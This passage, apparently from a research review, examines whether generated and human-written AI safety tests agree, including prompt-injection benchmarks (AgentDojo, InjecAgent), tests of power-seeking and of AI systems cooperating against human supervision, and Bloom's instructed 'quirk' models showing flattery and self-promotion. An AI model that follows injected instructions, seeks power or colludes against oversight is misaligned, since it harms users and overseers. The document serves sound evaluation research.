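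An interaction can appear on one scale and not on another. If α is 0.8 and every γ is zero, unsafe rates of 10%, 20% and 30% on curated tasks become about 20%, 36% and 49% on generated tasks. The shift is the same for every model in log-odds, but in percentage points it is almost twice as large for the least safe model as for the safest. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

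The gap in unsafe rates between generated and curated tasks may differ between models, but this interaction is hard to estimate. With 100 independent tasks in each set and unsafe rates near 20%, each rate has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. Estimating the interaction for two models involves four such rates, so its margin is about 16 points if their errors are independent. Running both models on the same tasks usually narrows this margin.

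To find which tasks cause an interaction seen across a whole set, researchers can test individual tasks or task families for differential item functioning between groups of models at the same level. An obvious group to check is models from the same company as the generator, which may be better at spotting a hazard in text that resembles their own.

To establish that models are at the same level, testers need anchor tasks, which are shared tasks that they trust to treat all models alike. Suppose a model related to the generator and an unrelated model both leak in 20% of the anchor tasks, but on the generated tasks the related model leaks in 10% and the unrelated model in 25%. This suggests that the generated tasks favor the related model, but the same figures would appear if the generated tasks were fair and the anchors were biased against it. Testers should therefore take anchors from several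 sources and check that the result holds when they drop any one source.

A small study will miss most differences between generated and curated tasks, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the sets are equivalent. Before the comparison, researchers should set an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that wouldn't affect how anyone uses the scores. The sets count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference falls inside the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which rule out a rate on the generated tasks that is too far above or below the rate on the curated ones.

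If the equivalence margin is 5 points and the observed difference is 2 points with a standard error of 4, the interval runs from −4.6 to 8.6 points. The difference isn't significant, but the study hasn't shown equivalence either. With a standard error of 1.5, the interval would run from −0.5 to 4.5 points, and the two sets would meet the equivalence criterion.

If the true unsafe rate is 20% in both sets, a study with one run per task needs about 1,100 independent tasks in each set to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 percentage points. A 10-point margin would require about 270. Rare failures need a different kind of margin, because two sets with leak rates of 1% and 5% could pass a 5-point test even though one rate is five times the other. Researchers could instead require that neither rate be more than, say, 1.5 times the other.

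### Correlations across a handful of models

Testers often judge whether two sets rank models alike by correlating the scores. Random error in either set pulls the correlation toward zero. To estimate what it would be without that error, psychometricians divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(R₁ × R₂).

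If the observed correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.70 and 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.60 ÷ 0.75, or 0.80.

The reliability estimate for each set should account for chance in which tasks were included. Rerunning the same tasks doesn't capture this, so it usually overestimates reliability. It is better to split the task families into two random halves and correlate the models' scores on them. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full set is about 2r / (1 + r), so a correlation of 0.54 between halves implies a reliability of about 0.70.

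The corrected correlation estimates how closely scores from the two sources would agree if each supplied unlimited tasks. It can show that the sources measure nearly the same thing, but scores on the actual task sets still correlate at 0.60. If the reliability estimates are too low, the correction exaggerates the agreement and can produce a correlation above 1.

The number of models usually limits the comparison more than the number of tasks. With 12 models, an observed correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.94, which includes both weak and almost perfect agreement. A corrected correlation of 0.80 is even less certain. In the example, the observed correlation of 0.60 has an interval of 0.04 to 0.87. Dividing both ends by 0.75 gives a corrected interval of 0.05 to 1.16, which is this wide even if the reliabilities are known exactly.

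The intervals should be wider if some of the models are related. If the 12 models provide only as much evidence as six unrelated ones, the interval for an observed correlation of 0.80 widens to between −0.03 and 0.98. Raising the lower end to 0.60 would take about 27 unrelated models. A study with fewer models can still show that two task sets disagree badly, or compare the unsafe rates of the particular models it tested.

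### One safety score or several?

Studies of text-only safety tests cover many more models, because the tests are cheap to run. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models to eight benchmarks. They used a version of item response theory that lets questions differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate stronger from weaker models. For the 134 models with complete scores, they then looked for groups of benchmarks on which the same models did well. One dimension explained 47% of the variance in the models' estimated levels, and three explained 77%. They call these three dimensions refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

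The results for refusal strictness show why the mix of tasks matters. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that sound harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). If a generator writes mostly harmful requests and human writers include more that only sound harmful, the two sets could rank models differently even if every task is sound. A shared blueprint avoids this by fixing the proportion of each kind of request.

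The three dimensions also match how the benchmarks were graded. All four benchmarks in the refusal group used language models as judges. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which define the contextual harm dimension, used text matching. Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA, which define the truthfulness dimension, used smaller trained scoring models. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet neither is in the refusal group. The dimensions may therefore partly reflect differences between graders, which is another reason to use the same grader for generated and curated tasks.

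Item response theory can also identify the questions that best distinguish models. Rivera and colleagues found that selected questions predicted full benchmark scores more accurately than random subsets of the same size, and that about ten questions, chosen to suit each model, were enough for several of the benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues cut the number of questions by at least 80% on every benchmark where a subset could reach a rank correlation of 0.90. But both teams judged a subset by how well it reproduced the full benchmark, so if the full benchmark rewards agents for doing nothing, a good subset will too.

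The selected questions can also seem to separate models better than they do. Rivera and colleagues divided the models into random halves and used one half to pick the 25 questions that separated models most sharply. In the other half, these questions kept only 28% of their estimated sharpness on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised these figures to 68% and 76%. An agent study with a dozen models would have far less data for choosing tasks. It should compare unsafe rates on the full sets, because the most informative tasks for a model are those it handles safely about half the time, so selecting them would change the unsafe rate.

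### Why four benchmarks seemed to disagree

Li and colleagues compared the rankings of models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found a Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, of 0.10. If comparable safety tests really agreed that little, there would be no reason to expect generated and curated tasks to agree. But four random rankings have an average W of 0.25, so 0.10 is lower than chance would usually produce. This can happen when one benchmark ranks models in the opposite order to the others.

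The four benchmarks were not meant to be interchangeable. AgentHarm tests openly harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. InjecAgent did almost nothing to help rank the models. Of the 11 models with results on all four benchmarks, ten had an attack success rate of zero on it, and one attack in 50 succeeded against Grok 4.20. AgentHarm also separated most models poorly. Excluding Grok, the models' scores ranged from 4% to 20% on 50 tasks, and sampling error could account for about half the variation.

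A more serious problem is that the AgentDojo attack success rates are probably reversed. They are 100% for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and lowest for Grok, at 40%. Li and colleagues calculated these rates as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. But in the original code, the security function checks whether the attacker's goal *has* been met, and Invariant Labs, which helped develop the benchmark, describes security the same way. One minus that score is therefore the share of attacks that failed.

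Li and colleagues appear to have used the Inspect version, because they list a workspace that is not in the original. The Inspect documentation defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but also calls this measure the "targeted attack success rate", which is the opposite. This could explain the mistake. The documentation alone isn't enough to rule out that the Inspect code reverses the score, which would make the published column right.

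Other results make that unlikely. The highest attack success rate among the ten models in the original AgentDojo comparison was 48%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was below 9% in both versions. Some of the attacker's goals take many steps, so even an agent that tried to follow every hidden instruction would probably fail at some of them. An agent that ignored every hidden instruction would have a rate of exactly zero. The published scores also imply that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in InjecAgent but fell for every one in AgentDojo.

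Llama 4 Maverick fits the published direction better. InjecAgent's attacks succeeded against it 42% of the time, and reversing the column would lower its AgentDojo rate from 92% to 8%. But InjecAgent gives the model a single malicious tool result, while AgentDojo requires it to work through a whole task, so a weak agent can look safe on AgentDojo. In the original comparison, Command-R+ solved only a quarter of the ordinary tasks and had an attack success rate of 1%.

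Li and colleagues argue that the 100% scores reflect real vulnerability because models ranked similarly across AgentDojo's workspaces. That consistency doesn't show whether a higher score means more or less vulnerability, since the rankings would agree just as well if every score were reversed.

W is about 0.15 when recalculated from the published scores of the 11 models, and about 0.45 when the AgentDojo column is also reversed. The reversal changes the strongest correlation between two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, from −0.53 to +0.53. Much of this agreement depends on Grok, which comes last on all four benchmarks after the reversal. Without Grok, the other ten models all tie on InjecAgent, and W for the other three benchmarks is 0.46, compared with a chance average of 0.33. The corrected results therefore no longer suggest that safety tests contradict one another, but they don't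 establish a general safety ranking either.

Reading a few of the AgentDojo runs would show whether higher scores mean safer or less safe behavior. Anyone comparing generated and curated tasks can catch this kind of error in advance by running two scripted agents on both sets, one that always takes the harmful action and one that never does. The first should have an unsafe rate of 100% and the second a rate of 0%.

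## Do generated and human-written tests give the same results?

Several teams have tested the same models on machine-written and human-written questions about the same trait or skill. Some found nearly identical rankings, while in other comparisons a model ranked last on one set of questions and first on the other. None of these studies changed only who or what wrote the questions, so differences in the results may not be due to machine writing.

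### One trait, two opposite results

The clearest safety example is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer et al., 2023), which used language models to write 154 sets of test questions. Sixteen sets concern risks from advanced AI, such as a desire for power or a willingness to cooperate with other AI systems against human supervision. One question asks whether the model would want to become President of the United States, and "yes" counts as the power-seeking answer.

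For each of these traits, the researchers wrote ten questions by hand and showed a model five at a time as examples for writing new ones. A second model scored the new questions on relevance and on whether the answer key looked right, and the researchers kept the best 1,000. Crowdworkers wrote another 300 to 1,000 questions per trait from similar instructions.

Crowdworkers also rated a sample of both kinds. The answer key was right for 93% of the model-written questions and 97% of the human-written ones, and average relevance was 4.13 and 4.39 out of 5. These ratings don't show how models will answer, and a question with a correct key may still measure something other than the intended trait. For another set, Perez and colleagues asked for statements that someone with the philosopher Derek Parfit's beliefs would reject. The generator often produced statements that nearly everyone would reject,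 such as support for slavery.

In 2024, other researchers gave the human-written and model-written versions of the 16 sets to two newer models. The share of answers that matched the trait differed between versions by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written power-seeking questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

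The differences were statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories. However, the significance tests used four repeated runs, so they account for chance in the model's answers but not in which questions each set contained. With only 300 human-written questions, the selection of questions alone could produce a gap of five or six points, but not one of 63 points.

The 63-point gap may still include a mistake. The researchers list inverted answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking among the faults in the model-written data, but they don't say whether they corrected the keys before calculating the rates. If they didn't, Haiku's true power-seeking rate on the model-written questions was 12%, and the gap was 13 points in the opposite direction. The keys were probably right when crowdworkers checked them, because two inverted keys out of 16 would have lowered the share of correct labels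 to below 88%. Anthropic may have introduced the error when it published the files.

Most of the disagreement would remain after this correction. Haiku's average gap would fall from 23 points to about 20, and correcting the wealth-seeking key as well would still leave it at about 16 or more.

The two versions also differed in format. The model-written questions always had two answer options, while some human-written ones had as many as eight. A model that picked at random would choose the power-seeking answer half the time with two options and an eighth of the time with eight. A few generated options contained hints such as "(CORRECT)", and some questions appeared ten or more times.

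### What happened when a newer model wrote the questions

The same researchers then generated new questions with a stronger model, and the average gap fell to 2 or 3 points. To get the gap that low, they had to extract the main topics from the human-written questions and tell the generator to write about them. For power-seeking, the topics included the US presidency and how people see the powerful.

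Differences in topic therefore explain some of the original disagreement. A model may agree to lead a charity but decline to run a country, so its power-seeking rate depends on how often each role appears in the test. Similarly, if people write account review tasks mostly about bank details and the generator writes them mostly about home addresses, an agent that guards bank details more closely than home addresses could look safer on the human-written tasks.

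The old and new generators used the same example questions and trait definitions, so better examples can't explain the change. The gap of 2 or 3 points reflects both the new generator and the topic list, so it is still unclear how much the stronger model contributed on its own. Researchers could separate the two causes by running each generator with and without the topic list, keeping the rest of the pipeline the same.

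The new questions still didn't read quite like the human-written ones. A simple classifier could distinguish the original versions from human-written questions with 99% accuracy, and it was still 70% accurate after the researchers matched the topics. Yet the models answered both versions almost the same way, so a recognizable machine style doesn't necessarily change the results.

The researchers left the topic list out of their final dataset because they did not consider the human-written questions a gold standard. When GPT-4o mini graded all the questions from 1 to 10, the original model-written ones averaged 8.1 and the human-written ones 7.2. Even the examples written by Anthropic's researchers averaged 7.5. The grading instructions favored questions that place the model in a realistic situation over those that ask directly what it wants, and a model may also rate model-written text higher.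 The crowdworkers, by contrast, had rated the human-written questions slightly higher. Whichever questions are better, a gap of 2 or 3 points in results shows only that the new questions reproduce the results of the human-written ones, including any bias from the topics that people left out.

The researchers also used a check that doesn't require comparison with human-written questions. They told GPT-4o mini to answer in the most power-seeking way it could, and then in the least. If the questions are sound, the measured rate of power-seeking answers should be 100% under the first instruction and 0% under the second. If the model's answer to a question doesn't change with the instruction, the question may be ambiguous or mislabeled, or the model may be refusing to answer it. This check would also expose an inverted answer key.

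Perez and colleagues got better results with a much tighter format. Winogender is a hand-written set of 60 sentences, each with a person in a named occupation and a missing pronoun. It measures how closely a model's choice of "he" or "she" follows the real share of women in each occupation. They spent 40 hours building a pipeline that generated 3,000 such sentences. For all but the smallest of the pretrained models they tested, the estimate from the generated set fell within the original's confidence interval. This is a lenient test, because 60 sentences give a wide interval, but the format also leaves a generator little room to write sentences that measure something else.

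### Valid questions that were easier

Reading tests allow a closer comparison because generated and human-written questions can use the same passages. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two tests that crowdworkers had written. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negation implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as counting or subtracting figures in a passage.

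GPT-4 Turbo produced few valid questions when the researchers gave it the original crowdworkers' instructions. After several rounds of new prompts and filters, one of the researchers judged 72.8% of the generated CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the generated DROP questions valid under the original guidelines.

Sixteen language-processing researchers judged generated and human-written questions side by side. On CondaQA, they considered 64.5% of the generated questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones. On DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. There were only 31 or 32 questions of each kind, so the generated ones led by two questions on CondaQA and one on DROP. This is reasonable evidence that the generated questions weren't much worse, but not that they were better.

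Gill and colleagues then tested five models on the generated questions that had passed their checks and on a sample of the originals. CondaQA scores are the percentage of correct answers, and DROP scores measure how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
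| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, by an average of about 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. The five models rank in the same order on both versions of DROP, but on CondaQA, GPT-4o moves from last place to first.

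The researchers also scored CondaQA more strictly, giving a model credit for a question only if it answered correctly for all four versions of a passage. Three of the versions are edited to reword the negation, change what it applies to or remove it. Of the five models, Llama scored highest on the human-written sets of four, at 51.2%, and lowest on the generated ones, at 36.4%. Judging by the published percentages, Llama got only 22 of 43 human-written sets and 16 of 44 generated sets right. A drop of that size could be chance, but that seems less likely given that three of the other four models improved.

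Some of the difference in difficulty comes from how the researchers and the original developers selected the questions. The people who wrote DROP had to find questions that an older reading model could not answer, and the generator had no such requirement. Gill and colleagues also kept a generated question only if at least two of three annotators gave the same answer, but didn't apply this filter to the originals. Filtering out ambiguous questions would make the generated set easier. These differences could explain a good part of the 21-point gap on DROP. The gap on CondaQA was smaller, so they leave less to explain there.

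Gill and colleagues suggest another cause. Their prompts led GPT-4 Turbo through each question in small steps, with a check for each requirement. This made more questions valid, but it may also have made them simpler. In a safety test, simpler tasks could raise or lower the unsafe rate. A plainly written account-review task would make the bank details easier to notice, which should reduce leaks, but it would also help weak agents reach the step of sending the email.

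### Very high correlations

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports much closer agreement. It describes BenchMaker, which writes multiple-choice tests from a short description of the skill to be tested, without needing sample questions or source documents. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to generate counterparts to three human-written benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, and ran 12 models on both versions. The average rank correlation between the two versions was 0.966.

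The generation method made a large difference. When Yuan and colleagues only asked GPT-4o mini for mathematics questions, models' scores on them had a correlation of 0.69 with their scores on the human-written benchmark. BenchMaker raised this to 0.94 by having the generator check each step of its work, solve its own questions several times and vary the subject matter. It also gave the generator harder questions as examples, so that later ones became more difficult. As a result, the hardest questions were about as difficult as those in the human-written benchmark, which was not true of GPT-4 Turbo's reading questions.

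In a hand check of 80 generated questions, three had the wrong answer marked as correct and three had no correct option, a fault rate of 7.5%. The tests still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

One reason is that the 12 models were very different from one another. They ranged from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and early chatbots such as Vicuna to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen-Plus, and almost any reasonable test would put most of them in the right order. Suppose the models' true scores have a standard deviation of σ, and each test adds its own independent error with a standard deviation of δ. The expected correlation between the two tests is then

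correlation = σ² / (σ² + δ²).

If σ is 20 points and δ is 4, the correlation is 0.96. If the models are closer together, so that σ is also 4, the same two tests have a correlation of only 0.5.

The results from Gill and colleagues fit this pattern. The ranking of the five models changed on CondaQA, where their scores on the human-written questions had a standard deviation of less than 5 points, but not on DROP, where the standard deviation was almost 9 points. Choosing between two leading agents is more like the CondaQA case, so a correlation of 0.97 across a mixture of strong and weak models is weak evidence that generated tests would rank those two agents the same way as human-written ones.

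### Questions written from documents

A generator can also write questions from a document, which sets the subject and supplies the facts. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had 13 models write new questions about passages from 12 existing question-answering datasets. They then compared model rankings on the new questions with rankings on the originals.

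When the researchers mixed questions from five of the generators, the rank correlation was 0.91 for multiple-choice questions but 0.61 for open-ended ones. Open-ended answers leave more room for differences in style, and another language model has to grade them. With so few models, the gap could be partly due to chance.

Results for individual generators varied even more. On multiple-choice questions, the rank correlation ranged from 0.25 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick. Small models were often poor generators, but strong models weren't always good ones. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on the questions that GPT-4.1 mini wrote, so those questions barely distinguished between models.

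The likely reason is that GPT-4.1 mini's questions were too long. The generators had to make each question understandable without the passage, and some included so much detail that they gave away part of the answer. A privacy task could have a similar problem if the generator explains who the contractor is, what the contractor may see and why page six matters, because the agent then has little left to work out. Length alone isn't a reliable warning sign, since the generated questions on CondaQA were shorter than the human-written ones and still easier.

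Majurski and Matuszek compared machine-generated questions with human-written ones that a model had partly rewritten. Llama 4 Maverick reworded most of the human-written questions so that they made sense without the passage, and wrote wrong options for those that had none. Of the generators tested, Maverick also produced the multiple-choice questions that agreed best with the human-written ones. Its rewording probably doesn't explain this, because the results barely changed when two other models did the rewording.

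In a more demanding test, they used open textbooks to recreate six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level knowledge. The generator had no access to the original questions, and the topics did not have to match. The rank correlation was still 0.83. They checked 120 of the new questions by hand and found nine faulty (7.5%), the same rate as in BenchMaker.

### Good for one comparison and bad for another

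A generated test can rank one kind of system accurately but not another. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) studied systems that search a document collection and pass the most relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. They had GPT-4o write 100 questions for each of four document collections and compared the results with those from 94 to 100 human-written questions per collection.

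In one experiment, the researchers changed the search settings but kept the same language model. The system could pass on one passage, up to five, up to ten, or ten regardless of relevance. These four settings ranked mostly the same on generated and human-written questions. Average agreement, measured by Kendall's τ, ranged from 0.67 to 0.84 for several common answer-scoring methods, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones.

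In the other experiment, the researchers kept the search settings fixed and compared five language models. This time, agreement was erratic. For some collections and scoring methods, τ was close to zero or negative, so models that ranked low on the human-written questions ranked higher on the generated ones.

The search settings were easier to compare than the language models. A system that sees only one passage has less information than one that sees ten, and most tests will show the difference. The language models had no such predictable ranking. They also wrote in different styles, so changes in the wording of the questions could affect some models more than others. The human-written questions were often vague, as real users' questions are, while the generated ones asked for specific facts. A model that is good at guessing what a vague question means would therefore get no benefit from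 that skill on the generated set.

Van Elburg and colleagues also suspect that the questions GPT-4o wrote favored GPT-4o, one of the five models. They didn't test this with a second generator.

Both experiments included too few systems to support firm conclusions. With four settings there are only six pairs to compare, and reversing a single pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.67. The two human-written business collections may also have favored models that wrote like an existing AI assistant. Their questions came from employees' conversations with that assistant, and their reference answers were its replies after human editing.

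This suggests that generated safety tasks may be more reliable for comparing two versions of one agent than for comparing agents from different companies. If a developer adds only a confirmation step before every outgoing email, the effect should appear in most reasonable privacy tasks. Two companies' agents differ in many ways, and the generator's habits could affect the result through any of those differences. This is an inference from question answering, and nobody has tested it on agents.

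### When the generator takes its own test

Researchers can check whether a test favors the model that generated it by generating the test with a different model and seeing which models' results change. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *RankJudge* with a test of how well language models judge conversations. Each item is a pair of conversations between a user and an assistant about the same document. The generator plants one flaw in one of them, such as an invented fact or a forgotten instruction. The model being tested gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the type of flaw.

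GPT-5.5 wrote and checked 1,200 pairs of conversations for the main version, and 652 remained after filtering. Tang and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.7 write a smaller set with the same instructions and source material, which yielded 107 usable pairs. They ranked 21 models on each set.

| | Rank when GPT-5.5 wrote the test | Rank when Opus 4.7 wrote the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 |
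| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 3 |

Each generator did much better on its own test. The other 19 models stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979, so none of them moved more than four places relative to the others. These 19 included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the advantage seems mostly limited to the generator itself, not shared by every model from the same company.

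The second set is small, and several models near the top were close together. In the main version, GPT-5.5 was about 200 points from seventh place on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, and Opus 4.7 was about as far from third. With 107 pairs, the 95% margins would be roughly 160 points for GPT-5.5 and 110 for Opus. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain either the rise of Opus or the fall of GPT-5.5, though it is somewhat more plausible for the fall. Both models moved in the direction self-preference predicts, which makes that explanation more convincing.

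RankJudge measures a skill close to one that safety tasks require, though it isn't a safety test. An agent that handles the account review has to notice that something on page six doesn't belong in the email. If a model is better at spotting problems it planted itself, it will look safer on its own tasks than on tasks from other sources.

Faulty answer keys are another possible source of bias. Yuan and colleagues argue that errors in a generated test don't affect whether one model is significantly better than another, but they assume that both models do equally well on the faulty questions. A generator that takes its own test may do better on them, because it may repeat the mistake it made when writing the key. Suppose 7.5% of the questions are faulty, and the generator's answers match the wrong key on 80% of them while a rival's match on 30%. The faulty questions then give the generator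 an advantage of 3.75 percentage points over the rival.

A model doesn't always have an advantage over other models on questions it generated. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the generated reading questions for Gill and colleagues, but it scored only 3 points higher on the generated version of CondaQA than on the human-written one, while GPT-4o scored 14 points higher. On DROP, GPT-4 Turbo's gain was close to the average. Developers can't assume a standard correction for this effect and have to measure it for each test.

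### Using several generators

The simplest precaution is to leave the generator out of the ranking. When Tang and colleagues removed GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the rank correlation between their two sets rose from 0.917 to 0.979. But the best generators are often the models that people most want to test, so leaving them out isn't always practical.

Mixing generators makes the bias smaller. Suppose a model leaks private data in 10% of the tasks it wrote and 25% of the tasks that other models wrote. Its leak rate is 10% on a benchmark it wrote alone, but 22% if it wrote a fifth of the tasks and other models wrote the rest. Mixing also protects against choosing a poor generator. In the multiple-choice comparison by Majurski and Matuszek, the mixture agreed with the human-written questions better than 12 of the 13 individual generators did. A poor generator can still weaken the mixture, so developers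 should check each one separately before mixing them.

A developer can remove the bias by never scoring a model on its own tasks, but the models are then tested on different tasks. Suppose models A, B and C each write a third of the tasks, and all three leak in 10% of A's tasks, 20% of B's and 30% of C's. When scored only on other models' tasks, A has a leak rate of 25% and C has 15%, although they are equally safe. The developer can compare two models fairly by using only tasks that neither wrote. A and C both leak in 20% of B's tasks.

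With many models, it is easier to fit a Rasch model to all the results. Tang and colleagues used an equivalent rating method, which can place models on one scale even when they haven't all seen the same items, as long as they share enough of them. Developers should also publish each agent's unsafe rate for each generator, so that readers can see whether any agent does unusually well on tasks it generated.

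Several generators may still have the same gap, such as always putting the private data in an attachment, and agreement among their tasks would not reveal it. Human-written tasks can help find such gaps, although people have blind spots too.

### The missing comparison for agents

All the comparisons above use text, mostly short questions with fixed answers. For agent tasks, the generator may also have to build a working environment, such as a mail server, and the model can fail before it reaches the decision being tested. Generated and human-written agent tasks could therefore give different results for reasons these studies couldn't detect. Anthropic has compared Bloom with a hand-built test, but a brief search found no agent safety benchmark that reports separate results for its generated and curated tasks.

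Comparing results on generated and human-written tests would probably take little extra work for some benchmarks. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which presents an automated system for generating agent safety scenarios, analyzes 2,688 runs on its seed scenarios alone. In those runs, models that acted unsafely less often tended to complete more legitimate work, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between unsafe rate and completion. If people wrote or checked the seeds, repeating the analysis on scenarios generated from them would show whether the unsafe rates and this correlation stay the same.

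*SafeMind* (2025) covers agents that plan physical actions, such as household robots. It takes a small set of high-risk examples from existing benchmarks and uses several models, including DeepSeek and Qwen3, to write new tasks from them. A script checks that the planned actions are possible, and human reviewers approve each task. Some approved tasks become examples for the next round, so later tasks may be several steps removed from the original benchmarks. If the developers recorded each task's round and the model that wrote it, they could check whether rates of unsafe behavior or model rankings change as tasks move further from the original examples.

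## Can generated tasks detect known behaviour and predict real use?

Human-written tests may be wrong, so they are an uncertain standard for generated ones. Developers can instead run generated tasks on models whose behavior they already know, or compare the results with what models do in real use. The first check takes little effort, and at least one generator has largely passed it. Comparing results with real use is harder, and most of the evidence so far comes from chatbots.

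### Models that differ on purpose

Psychologists validate a depression questionnaire partly with a known-groups test, in which they give it to people with and without the diagnosis. If both groups score the same, the questionnaire isn't measuring depression. AI developers can create the groups themselves by instructing or training an ordinary model to show some behavior. Researchers call the result a model organism. For the account review, a developer might secretly tell one copy of a model to share whatever anyone asks for and give another copy no such instruction. A sound set of privacy tasks should find a higher leak rate in the first copy.

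Anthropic's generator Bloom, released in December 2025, went through this test. It works in four stages. In the understanding stage, a model expands the researcher's description of the behavior into an account of how it might appear. In the ideation stage, a model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a user, an environment and instructions for the tested model. In the rollout stage, a model plays the user and simulates the tools while the tested model responds, until the behavior appears or the run reaches a set number of turns. In the judgment stage, a model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behavior, and another model summarizes the whole suite. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score 7 or more.

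In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested ten quirks, including flattery, deference to users and moral concern for inanimate objects. For each quirk, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a hidden instruction to show it, using Sonnet 3.7 instead if Sonnet 4 was already known to have the quirk. They generated 50 runs for the instructed model and 50 for the ordinary one, and repeated this three times. Neither the model running the scenarios nor the judge saw the instruction.

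The scores distinguished models with the quirk from models without it for nine of the ten quirks, with or without example transcripts to guide the generator. In Anthropic's chart, the rate of moral concern about objects rose from near zero to about 70%, and the rate of deference to users rose from near zero to about 44%.

The exception was self-promotion. With example transcripts, the ordinary model scored about 65% and the instructed one about 57%. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. If so, the suite should not have separated the two models. However, the researchers reached this explanation after seeing the result, and the scenarios may have contributed to the similar scores. Bloom's summaries include self-promotion in response to direct prompting, such as a request to compare the model with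 human alternatives. Many models might praise themselves when asked that, so less leading scenarios might have separated the two.

### Whether the judge can be trusted

These results depend on the judge. Gupta and colleagues hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviors and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75, GPT-5 0.47 and GPT-OSS-120B 0.23.

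With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for Opus 4.1's agreement is about 0.74 to 0.92, and agreement on a new suite could well be lower. The researchers had refined the judging prompts by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. They also chose transcripts from across the range of scores, and ranking a blatant case above an innocent one is easier than ranking two borderline cases.

A judge can also agree with people about a badly designed scenario. Suppose the simulated manager orders the agent to send page six to the contractor and insists that the customer has consented. The agent sends it, and both the judge and a human reader give the transcript 9 out of 10 for disclosing private data, even though the agent may have had good reason to think the disclosure was allowed.

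### What moves the scores

Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times to see how stable the scores were. Scores varied little between runs for scenarios with very high or very low averages, and most for those with middling averages. The same pattern appeared across five variants of each of ten base scenarios. This is partly because a scenario that averages 1.5 on a ten-point scale has little room to vary, but it still suggests that developers should run middling scenarios more times. After five runs, the standard error of a 50% leak rate is about 22 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for a 5% rate.

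Changing the model that ran the scenarios could have a much larger effect. Opus 4.1 wrote scenarios for three quirks, and four models ran them, with the same judge throughout. One quirk was becoming more and more cheerful during a conversation. The model instructed to show it scored about six points higher than the ordinary model when the other models ran the scenarios, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 did. The tested model had the same instruction in every case, so a low score can mean that the simulated user never gave the behavior a chance to appear.

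Bloom also reproduced a ranking from an earlier test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported a test of self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favor itself when it should judge neutrally. Bloom ranked the same four Claude models in the same order, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. There are 24 possible orders, so the rankings would match by chance about 4% of the time. But Bloom had four example transcripts that followed the system card's format, so this was closer to repeating the old test than to confirming its result with a new one. Without examples, Opus 4.1 tended to write a different kind of scenario.

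The ranking also changed with Bloom's settings. Agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.66 when the researchers varied the number of examples and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation. It fell to 0.38 when they varied the evaluator's reasoning effort across four levels, where random rankings would average 0.25. Gupta and colleagues write that Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased as effort changed. But W can't be lower than 0.60 if the same one of four models always ranks as least biased. Either Sonnet 4.5 tied for or lost that position at some levels, or one of the published figures is wrong.

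### Trained, hidden and rare behavior

A hidden instruction is a convenient way to give a model a quirk. But the instruction is present from the start of every run, so the resulting behavior may be more frequent and obvious than a quirk learned in training.

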